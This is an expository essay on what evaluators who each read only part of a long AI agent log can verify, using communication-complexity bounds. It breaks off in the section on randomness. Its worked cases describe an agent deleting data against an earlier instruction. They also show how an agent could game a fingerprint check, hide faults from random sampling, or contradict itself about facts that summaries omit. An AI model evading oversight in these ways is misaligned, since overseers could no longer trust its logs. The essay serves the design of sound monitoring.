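# What evaluators who each see only part of a long AI output can verify

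## Readers who each see part of a text

Communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how many bits separated parties must exchange to find an answer that depends on a whole input when each holds only part of it. It is relevant to checking AI output because AI systems now write reports, codebases and logs longer than any one person will read. An organisation that wants people to check such an output has to divide it among them, and what they can establish depends partly on what they tell one another.

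Suppose an AI agent (a model that works through a long task by itself, running commands and reading the results) produces a log of one million words. Two hundred readers get 5,000 words each, and somebody has to decide whether the whole log is acceptable. A reader here is a human or AI evaluator who sees one chunk of the output and any notes they receive. A note is a message from one reader to another, with its length measured in bits.

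Even if 200 readers each find no fault in their own chunk of an agent's transcript, the whole transcript may still contain one. Suppose the user tells the agent in chunk 12 to keep all saved data, and in chunk 160 the agent deletes some of it while tidying up old sessions. The instruction looks sensible and the deletion looks like ordinary housekeeping, so a reader who sees only one of these chunks can't detect the conflict. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar conflict to illustrate what a monitor of coding agents should catch, and points out that the evidence in long runs is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files.

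Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, illustrate the difficulty with a small case. One agent sees which connector a customer ordered and another sees which connector arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent must put the chance of a match at 50% whatever it sees, so they learn nothing by exchanging estimates, but exchanging the types answers the question. Chu and Shen also gave language models a larger version, in which orders and products had to agree on several attributes. Pooling the models' separate probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the underlying specifications gave it in all 60. Two of the three models had reported their own probabilities exactly, so for them the wrong answers came from information their messages left out.

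### Two budgets

People divide the log because they are short of time. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. At the average rate, a 5,000-word chunk takes 21 minutes and the whole log takes 70 hours. Those figures are for ordinary prose read once, and logs probably take longer. In *AgentGUI*'s (2026) user study, eight participants looking up facts in agents' records needed 145 seconds per question with a standard dashboard, and 90 seconds even with an interface built for the purpose.

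*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the details of agents' activity as dense, long, quickly generated and spread over components that can change or disappear. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when agents work faster than people can review, repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. In many of these cases a person could work out what any given passage meant with enough time, but nobody has that much time for each output.

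Dividing a text among readers does not reduce the total hours of reading. Two hundred readers at 21 minutes each still spend 70 hours between them. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a model in which an input is split equally among AI agents that pass messages and report to a manager. A single agent can do the work of any such team with the same total computation, up to a constant factor. With a team, though, no member has to take in the whole input, and the work sometimes finishes sooner.

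The amount people read is separate from the amount they pass to each other. The reading budget is the most that one reader can read, including both the chunk and the notes. The note budget is the maximum length of a note. A bound on one amount does not by itself bound the other. A scheme can require a lot of reading but only short notes, as when 200 people read every word of the log and each passes on a single bit. The reverse is also possible. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) treats human time as the scarce resource and counts only the bits a judge must inspect while two AIs argue opposite answers. It puts no limit on how much the AIs write.

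### Yao's model

The theory of how much the parties must communicate goes back to *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing* (Yao, 1979). One person knows an integer i, another knows an integer j, and they want to compute a yes-or-no function f(i, j). They exchange information one bit at a time, following an agreed procedure. Yao asked how few bits they need to exchange to find the answer. If they want to know whether i + j is odd, one bit is enough, because one person can send whether i is odd and the other can then work out the answer.

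The agreed procedure is a protocol, and its cost is the largest number of bits it uses on any input. The communication complexity of f is the lowest cost among all protocols that compute f correctly. In a one-way protocol only one message travels. By custom Alice holds x and Bob holds y; Alice sends a message z that depends on x alone, and Bob announces f(x, y) from z and y. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, writes the one-way complexity as a minimum over correct protocols of a maximum over inputs:

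min over protocols P of max over inputs (x, y) of the length of z

The number of bits Alice must send never exceeds the length of x, because she can always send all of x. Depending on the function, she may be able to send much less.

Call two of Alice's possible texts interchangeable if f gives the same answer for both, whatever text Bob holds, and suppose her texts fall into K classes of interchangeable texts. A deterministic one-way protocol, which uses no chance, then needs exactly log₂ K bits, rounded up. With fewer than K different messages, Alice would have to send the same message for two texts from different classes. For some text y that Bob might hold, the right answers for those two texts differ, but he would answer the same way for both and be wrong for one of them. K messages are enough because Alice can send the number of her text's class. In Yao's parity example K is 2, so Alice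 needs to send one bit.

That argument holds however clever Bob is. In Yao's model, both parties know f completely and can compute for as long as they like, but neither has the other's input. A lower bound in this model therefore applies equally to a human reviewer, the best language model of 2026 and any later model. Roughgarden stresses that such bounds are unconditional, unlike the many results in computing that hold only if P ≠ NP, which is unproven.

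A protocol that works for ideal parties can fail with real ones, who misread. In one of Chu and Shen's tests, the final model received a complete encoded table of 1,024 entries but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 after the experimenters gave it a larger allowance for reasoning. People can also miss errors in the parts they are given. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 participants oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks where they needed diagnostic evidence. The theoretical model leaves out such mistakes, so real readers may well need a longer note than the minimum it gives.

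In a randomised protocol, the parties can toss coins, either in private or on a tape that both can see. Roughgarden's standard requires a correct answer with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Any constant above one half would also work, since the parties can repeat the protocol and take the majority answer. The probability is over the coins, not the texts, so an AI under oversight must finish its text before it can see the coins. Otherwise it might choose a text on which those coins mislead the readers.

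All these definitions are worst-case. A bound of s bits means that any protocol with shorter messages fails on some input, which may be a very unusual one. Real logs are repetitive, so a late chunk often reveals something about an early one, and notes shorter than the bound may work well on most logs. Performance on typical logs is a fair guide when the agent that wrote them has no reason to mislead. But an agent that might be hiding something could misstate an early instruction when it repeats it later, so it is prudent to plan for the worst case.

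The model also requires that everyone know f. "Acceptable as a whole" is not a function, so somebody has to turn it into definite properties, such as that no action in the log breaks an instruction given earlier in the log. Each property then has its own communication complexity.

### Cutting the chain

Theoretical computer scientists proved these theorems with machines in mind. The theorems have been applied to AI systems only recently, by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues in October 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues in February 2026, and Chu and Shen in November 2026. None of this work covers a line of reviewers judging one long output. Results for that case can be derived from known theorems, and the derivation is short enough to give in full.

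Suppose the 200 readers work in a line. Reader 1 reads chunk 1 and writes a note of at most s bits. Reader 2 reads that note and chunk 2, then writes a note of at most s bits for reader 3, and so on, until reader 200 announces the verdict. Readers 101 to 200 can learn about the first half of the log only through reader 100's note, and the same limit applies wherever the line is divided.

Suppose Alice holds the first 100 chunks and Bob holds the rest. Alice can simulate readers 1 to 100, since each needs only a chunk she holds and the previous reader's note. She sends Bob the hundredth note, and he simulates readers 101 to 200 and announces the verdict. This is a one-way protocol that uses s bits and is exactly as reliable as the chain. If every one-way protocol for f needs more than s bits at this cut, no such chain can exist. The same argument applies at each of the 199 possible cuts, so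 the note budget must be at least the largest one-way complexity among them.

Theorists use this argument to study streaming algorithms, which read their input once, in order, with a small memory. The contents of the memory take the place of the note. *Deterministic Streaming Lower Bounds for Approximate Maximum Clique and Maximum Independent Set* (2026) lists as a standard fact that a problem's one-way communication complexity is a lower bound on the memory of any one-pass algorithm that solves it.

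An English word with its space takes about six characters, or 48 bits at eight bits a character, so a 500-word note is about 24,000 bits. Half of the log is 24 million bits, a thousand times as many. Many properties can be checked with far fewer than 24,000 bits. For others, the necessary length of the notes grows in proportion to the material, however well they are written. The best-known example is set disjointness (whether two parties' sets share any element).

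The readers might go through the log more than once, with reader 200 passing a note back to reader 1 between passes. In r passes, at most r notes cross the middle cut going forward and r − 1 coming back, for a total of 2r − 1 notes and (2r − 1)s bits. *Settling the Pass Complexity of Approximate Matchings in Dynamic Graph Streams* (2024) gives the same count for algorithms, showing that one that makes p passes with s bits of memory yields a two-party protocol of 2p − 1 messages. The total should now be compared with two-way communication complexity, which can be much lower than one-way because a reader can reply to earlier notes. With three passes and 500-word notes, five notes totaling 2,500 words cross the cut, and the reading time rises from 70 hours to 210.

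This bound is the same whether or not readers remember their chunks from one pass to the next, because Alice and Bob also remember everything on their own sides. Moving readers to different chunks does matter. Someone who reads chunk 12 on Monday and chunk 160 on Tuesday carries whatever they still remember across the cut, which may be much more than a note would hold. If an organisation moves its reviewers around, the note budget doesn't count the information they carry this way.

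### Trees and shared boards

A chain is slow because reader 200 cannot finish until the other 199 have, so the work takes at least 70 hours from end to end. Most practical schemes instead use a tree of summaries, whether the evaluators are human or the software splits a document among several models. For example, each of the 200 readers summarises a chunk in 500 words. Twenty more readers each take ten of those summaries, 5,000 words in all, and write a 500-word summary of them. Two more readers each do the same with ten of the new summaries, and a last reader takes the final two and decides. At Brysbaert's average reading rate, the longest path through this tree takes about 67 minutes, not counting writing time.

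The cut argument also applies to a tree of readers. Suppose Alice holds all the chunks under any one branch and Bob holds the rest. Only one summary leaves the branch. Alice can produce it alone, and Bob can run the rest of the tree once he has it, so this is again a one-way protocol of s bits. Each of the two summaries that reach the last reader condenses 500,000 words into 500. The tree is faster than the chain, but it doesn't let more information out of a branch, and it has the disadvantage that readers in one branch see nothing from the others. In a chain, reader 160 might already have a note about saved data when they reach the deletion. In the tree, whoever reads chunk 160 has to guess that a deletion that looks like routine clean-up is worth some of the 500 words.

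Readers might also post their notes on a shared board that everyone can see. Theorists use this arrangement for problems with many parties, as in *An Unconditional Space-Approximation Lower Bound for Semi-Streaming Matching* (2026), and measure communication by the total number of bits on the board. If the readers are split into two groups in any way, Alice can play one group and Bob the other, each sending the other whatever their group posts, in the agreed order. Their conversation has the same length as the text on the board, so the total number of bits posted must be at least the two-party communication complexity of f for every possible split.

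The bound applies to the total number of bits posted, so each reader's share can be small. If k readers post s bits each, the board holds ks bits, and a property that needs 24,000 bits requires only 120 from each of the 200 readers, or about two and a half words. This does not escape the note budget, because someone has to read the board. If every reader posted 500 words, the board would hold 100,000 words, twenty times the length of a chunk.

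### Notes and text share one reading budget

In every one of these arrangements a reader's chunk and incoming notes must together fit the reading budget. For a chain, with the chunk, the note and the budget all in words, this is simply

chunk + note ≤ reading budget

If each reader in the example is limited to 5,500 words, or about 23 minutes of reading, they can read a 5,000-word chunk and a 500-word note. If checking the property in question requires longer notes, the chunks have to be shorter, so covering the log takes more readers, each of whom also has a longer note to read.

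| Words per note | Words per chunk | Readers needed | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5,000 | 200 | 77 hours |
| 2,500 | 3,000 | 334 | 128 hours |
| 4,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 385 hours |
| 5,400 | 100 | 10,000 | 3,851 hours |

The times again assume a reading speed of 238 words a minute. The growth is slow at first, and a well-funded organisation could accept the second row, perhaps even the third. By the last row, readers spend nearly all their time on one another's notes. At 5,500 words, they have no time left for the log. Hiring more people does not help, because it increases how much the group can read in total but not how much each reader can take in from earlier readers.

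## Properties that short notes are enough to check

Readers can check several useful properties with notes of 120 bits or less, and some with a single bit. Notes this short leave nearly all of the reading budget for the log.

### Faults visible in a single chunk

A property is local if the whole text has it whenever each chunk passes a test that can be run on that chunk alone. Examples are "the log contains no password in plain text" and "the agent never runs a command from the forbidden list". In a chain, each reader sends the next one bit, which records whether every chunk so far has passed. In a tree, each branch sends up one such bit for its own chunks.

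The verdicts take few bits to report, but combining 200 of them this way makes false alarms likely. If each reader wrongly flags a sound chunk 1% of the time, a perfectly sound log has an 87% chance of collecting at least one flag. Someone therefore has to recheck the flagged chunks before rejecting the log. Because only one reader sees any given password, the chance that the group misses it equals that reader's chance of missing it.

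Some faults span two chunks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify what agents do, gives the example of a rule that an agent must verify a tool's output immediately after each call. If the call is the last entry in chunk 12, one reader sees the call and another sees the entry after it. If the two entries together never exceed 100 words, starting each chunk with the last 99 words of the previous one ensures that at least one reader sees both. Covering the million-word log then takes 205 readers instead of 200.

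Whether a rule is local can depend on how the agent's software writes the log. Another rule in the survey forbids access to data while the agent is not authenticated. If every entry records whether the agent is logged in, each reader can check the rule alone. If the log records only logins and logouts, the login that permits an access in chunk 160 may be in chunk 12, too far back for any reasonable overlap between chunks to cover. In that case, the previous reader can pass on one bit recording whether the agent was logged in at the end of the previous chunk.

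### Rules with a fixed number of states

The login rule is a finite-state rule. A reader can check such a rule in one pass through the text, from start to finish, by remembering only the current situation, or state, out of a fixed number of possible ones. The login rule has three states: logged in, logged out, and rule already broken.

A slightly larger case involves the locks that programs often take on a file or database so that nothing else changes it while they work, and release afterwards. If there are two locks, A and B, and the agent must release each lock before taking another, there are four states: free, holding A, holding B, and broken. The log is acceptable if it ends in the free state.

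If the readers work in sequence, each one writes down the state at the end of their chunk, which takes 2 bits. A shorter note would not be enough, because texts that end in different states can get different verdicts even if the remaining text is the same. In general, the number of bits needed is log₂ of the number of states, rounded up, if the rule has no redundant states.

If the readers work at the same time, the reader of chunk 2 cannot know which state chunk 1 ends in. That reader can instead work out the ending state for each of the four possible starting states and send all four answers. Each answer takes 2 bits, so the note is 8 bits long. The table gives these notes for a short log split into three chunks.

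| Starting state | Chunk 1: take A, release A, take B | Chunk 2: release B, take A | Chunk 3: release A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Holding B | Broken | Broken |
| Holding A | Broken | Broken | Free |
| Holding B | Broken | Holding A | Broken |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The log starts in the free state. Chunk 1 moves it from free to holding B, chunk 2 from holding B to holding A, and chunk 3 from holding A back to free, so the log is acceptable.

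Looking up one table's result in the next gives the right answer because chunk 1 can affect chunk 2 only through the state at the boundary. For every starting state, the two tables therefore give the same result that a single reader of both chunks would have found. The same step adds chunk 3, and so on to the end. A coordinator can also start with any pair of neighbours, as long as the chunks stay in left-to-right order. For example, the combined table for chunks 2 and 3 leads from holding B to free and from every other state to broken, and applying it to the result of chunk 1 gives free again. *Simultaneous Finite Automata* (Sin'ya, Matsuzaki and Sassa, 2014) proves that this works for any division of the text. Because separate pairs can be combined at the same time, two hundred tables merge in eight rounds.

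Working in parallel requires longer notes as the number of states grows. A rule with n states has up to nⁿ possible tables, so a note may need n log₂ n bits. For 100 states that is 665 bits, or about 14 words, where a reader in a chain would send 7 bits. Usually far fewer tables occur. For the search patterns in common use, Sin'ya and colleagues found no more tables than the square of the number of states, which at most doubles the length of the sequential note. The lock rule also produces few tables. A chunk with no lock events leaves every state unchanged, and a chunk whose events contradict each other leads to the broken state from every starting state. Any other chunk avoids the broken state from exactly one of the three unbroken states, and ends in one of those three. That makes 11 possible tables out of 256, which 4 bits can number.

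Composing tables is exact, but it also requires whoever reads a chunk to follow it from every starting state (*Certified Split Points for Parallel Lexing*, 2026). *A Speculative Parallel DFA Membership Test* (2012) describes rules that avoid this work because the single character before a chunk determines its starting state, unless the text has already broken the rule. For the lock rule, the last lock event before the chunk would determine the starting state in the same way, but in a real log that event might be 40 chunks back.

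Rizvi-Martel and colleagues show that the pairing scheme is close to the best possible. They prove that for rules such as whether a text contains an even number of ones, the number of messages must grow in proportion to the number of readers, as it does in this scheme. The scheme also did well in their tests with language models as the readers.

Short notes are enough to check many of the rules that people want agents to follow. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a language for writing rules about the order, number and content of an agent's tool calls, with software that checks a finished record against them. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on workflows that required between 2 and 50 calls. Every model was least reliable at following rules about the overall order of calls. A reader who judges each call separately would miss an ordering mistake, since each call may be sensible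 by itself.

One of Elkoussy and Perez's examples, "every opened file must eventually be closed", needs a longer note when more files can be open at once. For a single file, the reader only has to pass on whether it is open. If any of ten files may be open, there are 1,024 combinations, so the note needs 10 bits, and each further file adds a bit. The note stays short for an agent that works on a few files at a time, but not for one that may have thousands open.

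Hauser proved that two parties can check a rule with a fixed number of bits, wherever the text is cut and however long it is, if and only if the rule is finite-state. *Regularity as seen by Alice and Bob* (Bojańczyk, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem with a proof. The theorem holds even if the parties have unlimited computing power and may reply to each other several times. If a rule is not finite-state, one-way notes for checking it must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the text's length.

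### Counts and running balances

Counting is at the upper edge of that gap, since its notes grow with the logarithm of the text's length. Suppose the agent claims in its closing report that it ran 48,210 tests. To check the figure, each reader adds the test runs in their own chunk to the total so far and passes on the sum. A count of up to one million fits in 20 bits, which can represent 1,048,576 values. If the readers are arranged in a tree, each branch sends its subtotal to the next reader, who adds the subtotals together.

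The note can be shorter if readers only need to check that the count stays within a limit. To enforce a maximum of 500 deletions, they can stop counting at 501, so 9 bits are enough. Small errors also matter less. If one reader miscounts by one, the exact total of 48,210 comes out wrong, but the same error hardly matters when the limit is 500 and the agent has deleted 30 files.

Some rules concern the running total along the way. Suppose the user approves sums of money from time to time and the agent may never have spent more than the user has approved so far. Readers in a chain pass on the unspent balance in whole dollars, or a mark that the agent has already overspent. This again takes 20 bits if the approvals never add up to more than a million dollars. Readers who work in parallel don't know the balance at the start of their chunks, so each one sends two numbers: the net change over the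 chunk, and the lowest point the balance reaches relative to where the chunk began. Two neighbouring chunks then combine as follows:

net = net₁ + net₂

lowest = the smaller of lowest₁ and net₁ + lowest₂

For example, in the first chunk the user approves $300 and then the agent spends $200, for a net change of +100 and a lowest point of 0. In the second chunk the agent spends $250 before the user approves another $400, for a net change of +150 and a lowest point of −250. Together the chunks have a net change of +250 and a lowest point of −150. The agent ended with $250 left but had overspent by $150 before the second approval, which the net changes alone would not show. The net change and lowest point take 41 bits.

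Adding subtotals works when each event belongs to exactly one chunk. It doesn't work for counting the different files that the agent touched, because two readers may count the same file. Roughgarden shows that an exact count of distinct items requires notes that grow in proportion to the material, even if the readers use randomness. A randomised estimate needs a much shorter note, but the note's length grows with the inverse square of the error allowed. Cutting the error from 10% to 1% therefore makes the note about 100 times longer.

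### Whether two long passages are identical

Suppose the agent had to move a contract from one system to another without changing it, and the log contains the text before and after the move. Each version is one million bits long, or about 21,000 words. Alice holds the original and Bob holds the copy.

Without randomness, Alice has to send the equivalent of the whole contract. For any two different originals, the right answers differ if Bob holds a copy of the first, so no two originals are interchangeable. There are therefore 2^1,000,000 classes, and the note must be one million bits long, which is more than a reader with a budget of 5,500 words could take in.

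Using randomness, Alice and Bob can check whether their texts are identical with a message of only 80 bits. *Amortized communication complexity of an equality predicate* (Nikishkin, 2012) describes the standard protocol. Alice treats her text as a binary number x, and Bob treats his as a number y. Alice picks a random prime p, divides x by p, and sends Bob p and the remainder as a fingerprint of her text. Bob divides y by p and compares the remainders. If p is below 2⁴⁰, the prime and the remainder take 40 bits each.

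The remainders always match if the texts are identical, and otherwise match only if p divides x − y. That difference is smaller than 2^1,000,000, so it has fewer than one million prime factors, since each is at least 2. There are about 41 billion primes below 2⁴⁰. The chance that Alice has picked one that divides the difference is at most one million in 41 billion, or about 1 in 40,000, whatever the two texts are.

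This estimate is cautious, because a number of that size can't have a million different prime factors. *Communication Complexity* (2010) gives a version, which it credits to Rabin, Simon and Yao, that draws only primes between n² and 2n² for texts of n bits. A difference below 2ⁿ has at most n/(2 log₂ n) prime factors in that range, about 25,000 in this example. The note grows to 82 bits, and the chance of error falls below one in a million.

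If the two readers already share random bits, the note can be even shorter. The shared bits mark about half the positions in the text at random, and Alice sends one bit to indicate whether the number of ones at those positions is odd or even. Roughgarden proves this works by considering one position where the texts differ. Whatever the other marks are, marking or unmarking that position changes the answer for exactly one of the two texts, so the answers disagree with probability exactly one half. Each repetition with fresh marks halves the chance of a mistake, and 20 bits bring it to about one in a million. Both readers must have the same million random bits for each repetition, which the theory assumes they do.

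The method still works when a text takes up more than four chunks, as a 21,000-word contract does. If the first part of a text has remainder r and the next part is an m-bit number v, the two together have the same remainder as r × 2ᵐ + v. The readers of the original can therefore compute the remainder chunk by chunk. The readers of the copy do the same, carrying p, the original's finished remainder and their own running remainder, 120 bits in all. A computer can do the arithmetic without anyone reading the contract.

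The prime, like the coins in any randomised protocol, must stay hidden from the agent until both texts are fixed. An agent that already knew p could change a payment clause, then try harmless variations elsewhere until the difference between the two versions was a multiple of p. If 45 places in the text each allow two wordings, the agent has 2⁴⁵ versions to choose from, and at least 32 or so should have the matching remainder. The altered contract would then pass the fingerprint check every time. Somebody outside the agent's control should therefore draw the prime once the log is complete, or use the kind of cryptographic digest that commitments rely on. That kind of digest is safe to announce beforehand if finding two texts with the same digest is too hard for the agent.

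A fingerprint only tests whether two texts are the same, character for character. One extra space makes the remainders differ, and Bob can't tell from the mismatch whether the change is an extra space or a new payment clause. So the method suits files, backups and quotations, but it can't help decide whether a summary is faithful to its source.

### Faults that occur often

For some purposes nobody has to read the whole log. Cut it into 2,000 chunks of 500 words, and suppose that 20 of them contain a fault that a reader would recognise on sight, such as an invented citation. If readers check 300 chunks chosen at random, they miss all the faults only if the 20 bad chunks all fall among the 1,700 that nobody reads. The probability of that is

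(1700/2000) × (1699/1999) × … × (1681/1981) ≈ 4%

Reading 300 chunks takes about ten and a half hours, compared with 70 for the whole log. The number of chunks needed hardly depends on the log's length. If the log were 100 times longer and still had a fault in 1% of its chunks, 300 random chunks would miss every fault about 5% of the time.

If only one chunk is bad, the same sample misses it 85% of the time. To bring that down to 5%, the readers would have to check 1,900 of the 2,000 chunks, so sampling would save them little reading. A sample can show whether an AI often invents citations, but it can't reliably find a single command that sent customer data to a stranger.

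Repetition helps somewhat. If an agent commits one fault in every log and readers sample each log afresh, the agent has about a 20% chance of getting through ten logs unnoticed, and about a 4% chance of getting through twenty. That may be good enough when the faults are small and somebody can repair them afterwards, but not when the first fault does the damage. As with the prime, readers have to draw the sample after the log is finished, or the agent could put its faults where nobody will look.

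The sampling argument assumes that a reader can recognise a bad chunk without seeing the rest of the text. Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, extends the argument to rules about the text as a whole. A text is ε-far from obeying a rule if at least a fraction ε of its letters would have to change for it to obey. In the usual definition, a tester reads a few randomly chosen letters and must accept a text that obeys the rule, and reject one that is ε-far, with probability at least 2/3 in each case. If the text breaks the rule but is not ε-far, either answer counts as correct.

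Alon, Krivelevich, Newman and Szegedy proved in 2001 that every finite-state rule has a tester whose number of queries depends on the rule and on ε but not on the length of the text. In *The Trichotomy of Regular Property Testing*, Bathie and Fijalkow (2025) show that if the tester fixes the positions in advance and never rejects a text that obeys the rule, the number of queries it needs is always zero, 1/ε or log(1/ε)/ε, up to constants that depend on the rule. The testers look for a passage or series of passages that no acceptable text could contain, such as "take A, take B" with no release in between in the lock example. When a text is far from obeying the rule, such evidence is common enough for a small sample to contain it.

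Some rules need no queries to test, which is a reason to be cautious about the definition. Bathie and Fijalkow give the example of a rule that a text must start with the letter a. Changing one letter makes any text comply, so no long text is far from complying, and a tester that accepts everything without reading it meets the definition. The same would be true of a rule that the first entry in a log must be the user's authorisation, however much depended on that entry.

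Testers can also find widespread faults that no single passage reveals. Suppose an AI produces a table that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the roughly one million strings of 20 bits, and claims that the table is linear. This means that for any two strings x and y, the entry for x + y is the sum of the entries for x and y, where 1 + 1 counts as 0 both in the entries and in each position of the strings. Roughgarden describes a test by Blum and colleagues that picks x and y at random, looks up the three entries and checks the sum. If making the table linear would require changing at least a fraction ε of its entries, a number of trials proportional to 1/ε will expose the fault with probability at least 2/3. Each trial needs only three entries, but they may come from anywhere in the table, so a reader with one continuous chunk could not run the test.

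As Roughgarden notes, property testers work well when violating a property of the whole input produces many small violations that a sample can hit. The agent that was told in chunk 12 to keep saved data and deleted it in chunk 160 produced only one violation. Removing the deletion would make the log obey the instruction, so the definition of property testing allows a tester to accept the log as it is.

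## Properties that need notes nearly as long as the facts they cover

When the agent deletes saved data in chunk 160, the reader of that chunk needs to know whether the user asked in chunk 12 to keep the data. One bit would be enough if the reader of chunk 12 knew which bit to send. But that reader writes a note before anyone knows which early facts will matter, and the first half of the log may contain thousands of facts. In such cases the notes have to grow in proportion to the number of facts. Randomness shortens the note needed to compare two long contracts to 80 bits, but here it saves at most a constant factor.

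### Looking up one early fact

INDEX is the simplest problem of this kind. Alice holds a string of n bits, and Bob holds a position i and has to name the bit at that position after a single message from Alice. In a long report, Alice's string could be a list of yes-or-no facts from the first half, and Bob's position could be the position of the fact that a later passage relies on.

Suppose an agent inspects 20,000 machines, and the first half of its million-word report states whether each one passed, at 25 words a machine. Near the end, the agent recommends connecting machine 14,207 to the company's network because that machine passed. To check that recommendation, a reader needs one of the 20,000 results. *Quantum Random Access Codes with Shared Randomness* (2008) uses the name "random access code" for a message meant to let a receiver, Bob, recover whichever one of the sender Alice's bits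 he needs. The paper points out that Alice can't just send that bit, because she doesn't know which one it is.

If Bob always has to be right, Alice's note must be n bits long. Any two different strings differ at some position, and Bob may hold that position, so Alice must write a different note for each of the 2ⁿ possible strings.

Now suppose Bob may be wrong 10% of the time, whatever position he holds. Alice and Bob can then use shared coin flips to choose 80% of the positions. Alice sends only the facts at those positions, which takes 0.8n bits, and Bob guesses the rest, getting about half of them wrong. A better scheme can shorten the note, but never below about 0.53n bits.

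The proof measures uncertainty, or entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event with probability q has an entropy of

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

which is 0.469 bits for q = 0.1. *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) gives the argument in a few lines and credits it to lecture notes by David Woodruff.

Suppose Alice's n facts are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no. Before the note arrives, Bob's uncertainty about her string is n bits, one for each fact. Afterwards he can guess any single fact with a 10% chance of error. Given his guess, all he doesn't know is whether the guess is wrong, so at most 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain about that fact. Uncertainty about a whole never exceeds the sum of the uncertainties about its parts, so at most 0.469n bits remain about the string. The note has therefore removed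 at least 0.531n bits. A note of s bits has at most 2ˢ possible values and can't remove more than s bits of uncertainty, so

s ≥ (1 − H(0.1)) n ≈ 0.531n

Bob looks up only one fact, but the proof covers all n because the same note has to work whichever position he holds. Shared coin tosses don't help because they are independent of the facts.

*Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata* proves the same bound and gives a scheme that needs only a few more bits, a number that grows with the logarithm of n. In outline, Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a list of about 2^(0.53n) reference strings, chosen so that any string Alice might hold matches one of them in about 90% of positions. Her note is the number of that reference string. They also shuffle the positions at random so that the mismatches don't always fall on the same facts.

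Some facts may deserve more accuracy than others. *Quantum Proofs for Classical Theorems* (2009) gives a version of the bound in which each fact has its own error rate, and the minimum length is the sum of 1 − H(error) over all the facts. If only 1,000 of the machines matter, readers could aim for a 1% error rate on those and guess about the other 19,000, which would lower the minimum to 919 bits. That works if the readers can tell in advance which machines matter. An agent that knew which machines the notes left out could contradict itself about them with little risk of being caught.

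### The note in English

At 48 bits a word, 20,000 bits fit in the space of 417 words. But a note that dense would be a string of arbitrary characters that nobody could read without a computer to decode it. A writer who picked every word freely from a list of 1,024 would convey 10 bits a word. Grammar makes real sentences more predictable than that, so the table's round figure of 10 bits a word is rather generous.

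| Chance that Bob is wrong | Shortest possible note for 20,000 facts | Words, at 10 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20,000 bits | 2,000 |
| 1% | 18,384 bits | 1,838 |
| 10% | 10,620 bits | 1,062 |
| 25% | 3,774 bits | 377 |
| 40% | 581 bits | 58 |

In the last row Bob does little better than a coin toss. *Coloring Graphs with Few Colors in the Streaming Model* (2025) uses the bound in this range, where the error is 1/2 − δ for small δ and the note must still have at least δ²n bits. So even a slight advantage over guessing requires a note whose length grows with the number of facts.

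A 2,000-word note fits within a reading budget of 5,500 words but leaves only 3,500 for the chunk. Covering the log then takes 286 readers and 110 hours of reading. Most people would write a longer note. If half the machines failed, the obvious note is a list of 10,000 five-digit numbers, which is nearly twice one reader's budget.

### Two halves that must not overlap

In the set disjointness problem, Alice and Bob each hold a set of numbers between 1 and n and have to decide whether their sets share a number. Suppose the user issues 20,000 numbered approvals, each good for one payment. Alice's set contains the approvals the agent used in the first half of the log, and Bob's contains those it used in the second half. If an approval is in both sets, the agent used it twice.

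Contradictions have the same form. If the first half of a report asserts one set of facts and the second half denies another, the report contradicts itself when any fact is in both sets. Faults that require two conditions also have this form. Suppose one half of a codebase writes customers' details to one set of files, and the other half publishes a set of files on the web. Each half may look harmless to its reader, but if any file is in both sets, the program leaks the details.

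INDEX is the special case of disjointness in which Bob's set has one element. Alice's set contains every machine that passed, Bob's contains only machine 14,207, and the two sets overlap exactly when that machine passed. One-way notes for disjointness must therefore be at least as long as those for INDEX, or at least 10,620 bits for 20,000 approvals and a 10% error. If Bob can reply, he can solve INDEX by sending Alice his position, which takes 15 bits, and getting one bit back. Disjointness still requires a number of bits proportional to n, however many messages they exchange.

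For protocols without randomness, a short proof is possible. Take three approvals, A, B and C, and consider only logs in which the agent uses each of them exactly once. There are eight such logs, since each approval can be in either half, and all eight are acceptable. Suppose two of them lead to exactly the same conversation between Alice and Bob:

| Log | First half uses | Second half uses |
|---|---|---|
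| 1 | A | B, C |
| 2 | A, B | C |
| Mixed | A, B | B, C |

The mixed log joins the first half of log 2 to the second half of log 1. Alice sees what she saw in log 2, and Bob sees what he saw in log 1. Each bit they send depends only on the sender's half and the bits already sent, so they send the same bits as before. They reach the same verdict, "acceptable", although the agent has used approval B twice.

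The argument works for any number of approvals. With n approvals, there are 2ⁿ logs that use each one exactly once. For any two of these logs, some approval is in the first half of one and the second half of the other, so joining those two halves gives a log that uses that approval twice. A correct protocol therefore needs a different conversation for each of the 2ⁿ logs, and some of these must be at least n bits long. Theorists call such a collection a fooling set, meaning that all its members have the same right answer but no two can share a conversation. Roughgarden uses this method to prove that disjointness needs at least n bits, which is 20,000 in this example.

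### Why randomness does not help

The last proof assumes that the readers use no randomness. If they could use it, they could check the logs the proof considers by comparing fingerprints. When the agent uses every approval exactly once, Bob can work out what Alice's set should be and compare fingerprints with her. The method fails if some approvals can go unused, because he can't tell what her set should be.

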